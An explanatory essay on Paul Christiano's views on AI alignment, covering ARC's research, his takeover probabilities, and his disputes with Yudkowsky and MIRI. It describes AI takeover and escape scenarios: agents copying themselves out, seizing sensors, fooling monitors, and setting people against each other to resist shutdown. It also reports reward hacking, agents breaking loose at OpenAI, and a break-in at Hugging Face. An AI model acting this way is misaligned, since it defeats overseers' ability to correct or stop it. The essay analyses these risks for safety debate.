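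Christiano wrote in August that ARC couldn't yet explain even the simplest trained networks to its own standard, and that explaining AlgZoo, its collection of tiny networks, would be a huge milestone. A commenter replied that a private tool had already explained them. For a 432-parameter network that finds the second-largest number in a list, the tool gave an accuracy of 0.953019, the same figure as random sampling. But a sample of a million inputs would typically miss the true accuracy by about 0.0002, so a match to six decimal places suggests that both figures came from the same sample. If so, the tool's calculation used the kind of evidence that ARC's rule excludes.

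ARC has meanwhile opened the easier problem to outsiders, with a contest to improve its estimates for random multilayer perceptrons.

### The case for going back, and the doubts

In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano starts from the methods that AI companies already use. He guessed that there was a 20–30% chance that these would break down, meaning that nobody could use them to get competitive work out of an AI without it taking over, before AI became better than people across the board. Most current research tries to influence how models generalise, to stop them from doing harm, or to detect when they are misaligned. He thought that attempts to influence generalisation were likely to fail together, because very capable models might always learn to do whatever training rewards, however developers adjusted the details. Attempts to prevent harm might also all fail at about the same point, when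 people could no longer recognise malicious behaviour even if somebody pointed it out. Developers who detected misalignment might not have a good response to it.

He also thought people could prepare for this now, because the problem was already visible. In his view, nothing conceptually surprising separates a model that tries to hack a website for reward from one that would try to take over a government. If existing methods failed, people might gain months or years by slowing down, but he expected that time to be chaotic, and AI might still be poor at the strategic and conceptual work they needed most.

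ARC's plan can work only if good explanations of neural networks exist and finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour it explains, which is what training does. Christiano thought the first condition very likely to hold, but gave the second less than even odds. He put ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals in time at about 10%, and estimated that its work over the next few years might cut the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%, which he considered an exceptional return for one organisation. If the plan was going to fail, he thought there was a significant chance of finding out within 6 to 12 months.

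The 10% is much lower than the even odds he gave in 2021, but the two estimates are for different events. The 2021 estimate was for anyone developing a convincing algorithm, while the 10% is for ARC succeeding with one particular approach before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He also wrote that he had underrated scientific understanding in 2016 and that it should now be the large majority of alignment work, with a little effort left for fundamentally new methods such as ARC's.

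One commenter thought Christiano was far too generous to existing methods. The commenter argued that companies were mostly adding more reinforcement learning and that current models already failed to follow human intentions, so it made no sense to speak of the methods scaling up. Christiano replied that developers could push existing methods much harder than they had. He regarded this as one of the main arguments against working at ARC, since the world might be lost through poor use of methods that could have worked.

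Another commenter doubted that the answer lay inside the network, arguing that whether an action is aligned depends on what somebody wanted, what they misunderstood and who else the action affects, none of which is in the weights. Christiano's answers to other readers partly address this objection. He expects developers to use the estimator to find the probability that an investigation would uncover something horribly wrong, and to see that probability jump when a takeover attempt begins. He doesn't expect an explanation to include a statement that the model is "trying" to take over. But a takeover that no investigation could uncover wouldn't raise the probability, and he said that case still needed philosophical work. It is the same problem as in the bank camera example, and ARC has been working on it for five years.

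Another objection was that explaining how AI thinks might help people build more efficient AI. Christiano had considered a similar risk in 2021, when he listed the ways his research might turn out to have done harm.

In September, Christiano wrote in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026) that he expected people to permanently lose control of superintelligence if they built it without more robust alignment. According to Patel's summary of their November interview, he thinks better graders and fixes for reward hacking (scoring well by cheating) will help for the next few generations of models, but no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. This is consistent with his 20–30% estimate from August, which covered all existing methods together. If three methods each had a 50% chance of working and failed independently, at least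 one would work 87.5% of the time, though correlated failures would lower that figure.

Patel adds in the summary that the hope is for AI to find the solution while it is rapidly improving. Christiano warned in August against relying on this, but he is also preparing for it. ARC is recruiting an engineer to automate as much of its research as possible.

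## How catastrophe might come, and the disagreement with Yudkowsky and MIRI

A few weeks before the AMA, Christiano published a story about how AI might ruin the world. In it, AI systems run factories, investment funds and armies, and developers train them to produce results that look good to whoever is checking. People build automated watchdogs to catch the systems cheating. People fix every problem the watchdogs can explain, which leaves only problems that no human can understand. In the end the AI systems take over the cameras and other sensors, so people's screens keep showing a thriving world.

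Christiano had said that such stories weren't his best predictions, so a reader asked him to suppose that AI had driven humanity extinct and to explain why. He kept the outline but made the people less competent. In this version, developers don't even use the best methods they have. Their systems generalise badly over long periods, so long-term forecasts don't reflect the real risk of a general collapse. The watchdogs give pretty good arguments about what is going wrong, and people deal with the obvious problems, but the rest are "not quite obvious enough that institutions can respond intelligently to them". Everything gradually goes badly wrong while everyone yells about it, and the machines never need to seize the sensors.

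For example, suppose AI managers run a country's food supply and their owners judge them on each year's costs. The managers save money by running down the grain reserves. A forecasting model trained only on one-year forecasts greatly underestimates the risk of famine within a decade. A watchdog points this out, but the shops are full, and any company that rebuilds its reserves loses business to those that don't.

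Before COVID, Christiano thought there was a moderate chance that people would show some exceptional competence once a problem was imposing massive economic costs and had everyone's attention. He found the response to the pandemic "par for the course", so he raised his probability of slow AI disasters that people watch unfold but fail to stop. He also raised his probability of disaster overall, though he hadn't worked out by how much.

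His answer about vaccines shows how such a failure can happen without anyone being stupid. A reader asked why nobody had run challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers. Christiano called his answer wild speculation. He thought the best version of these trials might have saved weeks or months, but that doctors took the norms protecting volunteers seriously, experimenters had little to gain, and manufacturers didn't want their names on a trial that went badly.

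Neel Nanda asked why so few researchers had written concrete accounts of an AI catastrophe. Christiano replied that any detailed story is almost certainly wrong, and that it is demoralising to publish one when somebody with the right background will spot the mistake and others may use it to discredit the author's whole view. He also thought that people who expected a very fast takeoff felt there wasn't much left to tell. He thought nobody had given a good description of a scenario in which the world falls apart for other reasons and a fairly weak AI takes over because people are fragile.

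### The probabilities

Christiano gave no overall probability of doom in the AMA. He gave estimates in April 2023 in a LessWrong post, *My views on "doom"*, which separated several events that people had been treating as one. He put 22% on an AI takeover, with 15% for AI that people build themselves and 7% for smarter AI that those systems build later. He put 20% on most people dying within ten years of AI that makes human labour obsolete, with 11 points from takeover and the rest from things like more destructive wars. He put 46% on people irreversibly messing up their future within those ten years, whether through takeover, other mass death or something else, such as a permanent dystopia.

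The same month, he told the *Bankless* podcast that there was perhaps a 50% chance of doom soon after human-level AI. This is close to the 46% and more than twice his probability of a takeover. He wrote that only the 15% had much to do with his job, and he didn't recommend deferring even to that number.

His figures from November 2026 cover much shorter periods. He told Patel that the risk of a takeover over the next year was more like 10% than 1%, and significantly higher if developers moved at full speed without slowing down for precautions. Wells (2026) reports in *Driverless* that Christiano opened his Hinton Lectures in Toronto that year by saying there was a "high risk" of takeover within three years, and called it something like a coin flip if development continued as fast as possible.

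| Date | Event | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | AI takes over at some point | 22% |
| April 2023 | Most people die within ten years of AI that makes human labour obsolete | 20% |
| April 2023 | People irreversibly mess up their future within those ten years | 46% |
| November 2026 | AI takes over within a year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
| November 2026 | AI takes over within three years, if development continues as fast as possible | About 50% |

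In 2026, Christiano used "takeover" to mean that AI systems pursuing their own goals are in control, and that a president who wanted to stop them would do no better than a private citizen trying to stop the US military. He thought it reasonably likely that many people would die, but he thought losing self-government would be terrible even if they didn't.

The coin-flip estimate depends on nobody slowing down, so it can't simply replace the 22%. But the one-year figure of about 10% has no such condition, and it is nearly half of the 22% he had earlier given for the whole future. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, reports that he changed his view partly because OpenAI's and Anthropic's systems had produced hundreds of mathematical results in about a month.

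Christiano also told the Toronto audience that an AI accident was the most likely reason that most people in the room would die. Wells's subtitle turns this into "AI will probably kill most of us", which is a stronger claim. Cancer, the leading cause of death in Canada, accounts for about a quarter of deaths, so AI could be the most likely cause of death for someone in that room even if its probability were well below 50%.

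### The takeover scenario of 2026

*Timelines are getting crazy short* (Häggström, 2026) summarises the catastrophe Christiano described to Patel as a much larger version of the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into a company that hosts AI models. In Christiano's scenario, a group of rogue agents gains effective control of the AI company that made them and copies itself out. Billions of superhumanly capable copies take over the infrastructure that runs on the internet, then overthrow the US government. Christiano stressed that the timing was very uncertain, but thought all this could plausibly happen within 6 to 12 months.

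In his lectures he explained why a government might fail to stop such a system. According to *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (Gibbs, 2026), he expected it to recruit human allies and set people with conflicting goals against each other. If a government then tried to shut it down, ordinary people couldn't tell whether the trouble came from AI, from a government abusing AI or from the technology companies.

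In the 2021 scenario, people fail because the problems are hard to act on, while in the 2026 scenario the AI deliberately makes them harder. The 2021 disaster also requires an economy that already depends on AI, whereas the 2026 one can start in a data centre while ordinary life looks much as it does now. Mowshowitz thinks Christiano might have outlined much the same world in 2016, apart from the timing. Christiano's 2019 essay *What failure looks like* partly supports this, since it described both a slow ending and a sudden one, in which AI systems that seek influence seize control during a crisis. But when readers asked for his best guess in 2021, he chose the slow one.

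In both versions, institutions can't respond in time, and his advice in 2026 was mostly about this problem. He thought AI might go from moderate effects to superhuman ability in a few months, and that developers' "brakes" might already be too weak for a change that fast. He therefore said they should slow down immediately, until they had the means to slow down later. One example he gave was not training GPT-7.

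Security was the most urgent part. If a company stopped for safety reasons after a rival country had stolen its methods, the rival could carry on, and the US would have to either continue work it thought unsafe or fall behind. Christiano told Patel that companies should therefore stop improving their training algorithms until they could protect them from theft, which would take months and possibly a year. He admitted that few people shared this view.

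### Hanson, Yudkowsky and "foom"

In a famous 2008 debate, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson argued about how fast such a takeover could happen. They disagreed about "foom", the idea that an AI able to improve its own design would rapidly become overwhelmingly powerful. Yudkowsky compared it to the first nuclear reactor. A reaction dies out if each neutron released leads on average to 0.99 more, but if it leads to 1.01, the reaction is about 20,000 times as large after a thousand rounds. In the same way, a project whose AI became slightly better at improving itself might suddenly leave everyone else behind. Hanson replied that progress comes from many small innovations that spread through the economy, so no single project would get that far ahead.

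A reader asked who was right, and Christiano mostly sided with Hanson. He thought earlier technological change was a good guide to AI and that Yudkowsky's reasons for treating AI differently were mostly weak. He liked the image of a blacksmith who walks into the town square with his mighty industry and makes everyone bow before him. Another commenter traced the image to Hanson's essay *I Still Don't Get Foom*.

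However, Christiano called Hanson's justification for his timelines "almost comically flimsy". Hanson had noticed that the economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years when people were foragers, every thousand years when they were farmers and every 15 years after industry arrived, and he used these jumps to estimate the next one. That gives only two transitions to extrapolate from, and the early data are poor. Christiano thought people should look at how existing technologies were improving.

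Christiano would rather have seen Hanson debate Carl Shulman, a researcher who expected fast growth but not the single runaway project Yudkowsky predicted. He imagined Hanson asking whether Shulman really called that a foom, and Shulman answering that it was pretty fast and would have crazy geopolitical consequences.

### MIRI's unwritten arguments and its mathematics

Christiano thought MIRI had many ideas that nobody had written up properly. His main example was why MIRI's staff expected machine learning to produce consequentialist behaviour (choosing actions for their effects on the world), especially in situations unlike those in training. He called their reasons hard to articulate.

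Yudkowsky set out some of his arguments later that year. Suppose a system searches through a vast number of plans for one that will cure a disease. Plans in which people switch the system off halfway tend to fail, so the search favours plans that prevent this, even though nobody asked for them. He argued that the danger comes from searching for whatever works, and that any AI that can solve very hard problems has to do something like it. Christiano's approval-directed agents were meant to avoid that search by choosing actions based on what an overseer thinks of them. The two men therefore disagreed about how much useful work an AI could do without planning far ahead on its own.

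When asked how well he could state Yudkowsky's view, Christiano said he might be the favourite to do it best among people who didn't currently work at MIRI, then corrected this to "probably not but I'm at least close". Yudkowsky had recently surprised him with his opinion on which reasoning tasks would be hard for the next language models. Christiano's claim to be close was bold, because he thought nobody had written Yudkowsky's arguments down, but he had been discussing them with MIRI for years.

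Christiano had a moderately favourable opinion of MIRI's mathematical research. Logical inductors, a method for giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them, had helped him think about how a reasoner might work. Cartesian frames, which describe different ways to divide the world into an agent and its surroundings, had also helped, though less. He would have significantly preferred work that went "for the throat" of alignment and dealt with such questions when they came up. He thought MIRI's research probably ranked below Vanessa Kosoy's work on the theory of learning agents and above the causal diagrams that Carey and Everitt defended.

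He gave MIRI and others with similar views more credit for their general warnings. He thought that if a sudden jump in computing power had made AI dangerous in 2021, their arguments about deceptive systems would probably have helped developers notice strange behaviour and pause.

Christiano had also become less optimistic about formally verifying neural networks. One simple method, interval bound propagation, passes ranges of numbers through a network instead of single values. If two inputs each lie between 0.4 and 0.6, for example, it calculates that their difference lies between −0.2 and 0.2. The method is crude because it gives that range even if the inputs are always equal and the difference is always 0. When Christiano learned that it did about as well as more elaborate methods, he became less impressed by those methods and suspected that they weren't addressing the hard parts of the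 problem. He also knew of no promising new ideas in verification since 2019. He called this only a somewhat negative update, since few people were working on verification with alignment in mind.

### Sudden or gradual

When a reader asked what divided alignment researchers, Christiano said they disagreed about whether AI would learn to do what its trainers wanted or merely to look good to them, and whether people could understand what it knew. They also disagreed about how much time people would have to adapt, and whether later problems would resemble those already visible. Yudkowsky was more pessimistic on all of these questions, but his late 2021 conversations with Christiano were mostly about how much time people would have.

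Yudkowsky expected abrupt jumps partly because of human evolution. Human brains are about three times the size of chimpanzee brains and have much the same general design, yet only humans have gone to the moon. If intelligence can pass a threshold like that, AI might do little for the economy until shortly before it could take over. He also thought regulation and slow-moving industries would keep earlier systems from showing up in growth figures. A smooth graph of a model's prediction error didn't reassure him, because nobody could tell from it which new abilities the next model would have.

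Christiano answered that evolution had not selected chimpanzees for skill with technology, whereas AI companies are trying to make useful systems and measure their progress as they go. Before anyone builds an AI that does a job extremely well, someone will usually have built one that does it slightly worse, and if the job is valuable, competitors will have invested heavily in improving it. That leaves few large and easy gains for one project to find. Yudkowsky thought Christiano overestimated how well investors and researchers notice what matters.

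The evidence Christiano and Yudkowsky had at the time didn't settle much of their disagreement. They discussed EfficientZero, an AI system that reportedly learned Atari games from far less practice than earlier systems. Yudkowsky thought the result, if true, would straightforwardly falsify Christiano's view as applied to modern AI. Two weeks earlier, he had posted a different result as "an iota of evidence" in Christiano's favour.

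Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding something to bet on because both expected fairly ordinary progress until late in the process. But they disagreed about whether, by 2025, an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school-age mathematicians. Christiano put the chance below 8% and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano also gave a 4% chance that an AI would solve the hardest problem in one of the contests.

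In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced systems that had scored 35 points out of 42 within the contest's time limits, exactly enough for gold. Both solved five of the six problems and failed on the last and hardest. Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but because he had only given a probability of more than 16%, the result favours him by a factor of about two. Someone who had thought the two men equally reliable beforehand should now think it about 67% likely that Yudkowsky is the more reliable.

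Christiano had written in 2022 that if this happened, he would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and of a fast takeoff from 30% to perhaps 50%. The first change seems better justified than the second, because progress was much faster than he expected but came through the kind of competition he had described. DeepMind's system had missed gold by one point in 2024, although it took up to three days on some problems, and two rival companies then reached gold within days of each other.

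### What still divides them

In June 2022 Christiano replied to Yudkowsky's essay *AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities* with a long list of agreements and disagreements. He agreed that there was a good chance AI would deliberately and irreversibly take power from people, that much alignment research avoided the main difficulties, and that AI might go from having large effects on the world to completely transforming it in years or even months. He also agreed that people had to get alignment right on the first attempt that mattered, but he thought they could learn from earlier failures. He expected AI to get better at research gradually, and to make superhuman contributions to other fields before it was improving itself extremely fast.

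MIRI still regards catastrophe as the default. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) wrote that if researchers build superintelligence with anything like current methods, the expected outcome is human extinction. They argued that AI wouldn't stay at human level for long, citing the board game Go, where programs went within a year from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. Christiano's argument from competition gives less reason to expect gradual progress in Go, because few companies had much to gain from a strong Go program before DeepMind spent heavily on one. For the same reason, Go is a poor guide to AI research in 2026, when several of the world's richest companies are competing.

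Nate Soares, MIRI's president, thought it more likely than not that humanity has less than ten years left (Gioino, 2026, *Ex–Google engineer Nate Soares hasn't added to his 401(k) in a decade*). Christiano's 50% chance over three years sounds at least as alarming, but it is the chance of a takeover that some or most people might survive, and it assumes that development continues as fast as possible.

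The two sides have moved closest on speed. Christiano's fear that automated AI research could get out of control within months is much closer to Yudkowsky's position in 2008 than to Hanson's. Christiano still pictures large companies with huge numbers of agents rather than one brilliant program. The mathematical results of 2026 are an example of AI transforming another field before superintelligence arrives, as he predicted in 2022.

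They also agree that people should slow down, but disagree about what would make it safe to continue. Christiano wants time to improve security and oversight, and he has joined the OpenAI Foundation's board. MIRI wants governments to stop the race to superintelligence altogether, and doubts that the companies will learn from their mistakes. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) points out that agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May, that the company only partly admitted it at the end of July, and that the public learned in August that things had been much worse. Christiano had argued that people could learn from failures like these, but in his 2021 story, people saw what was going wrong and still couldn't fix it.
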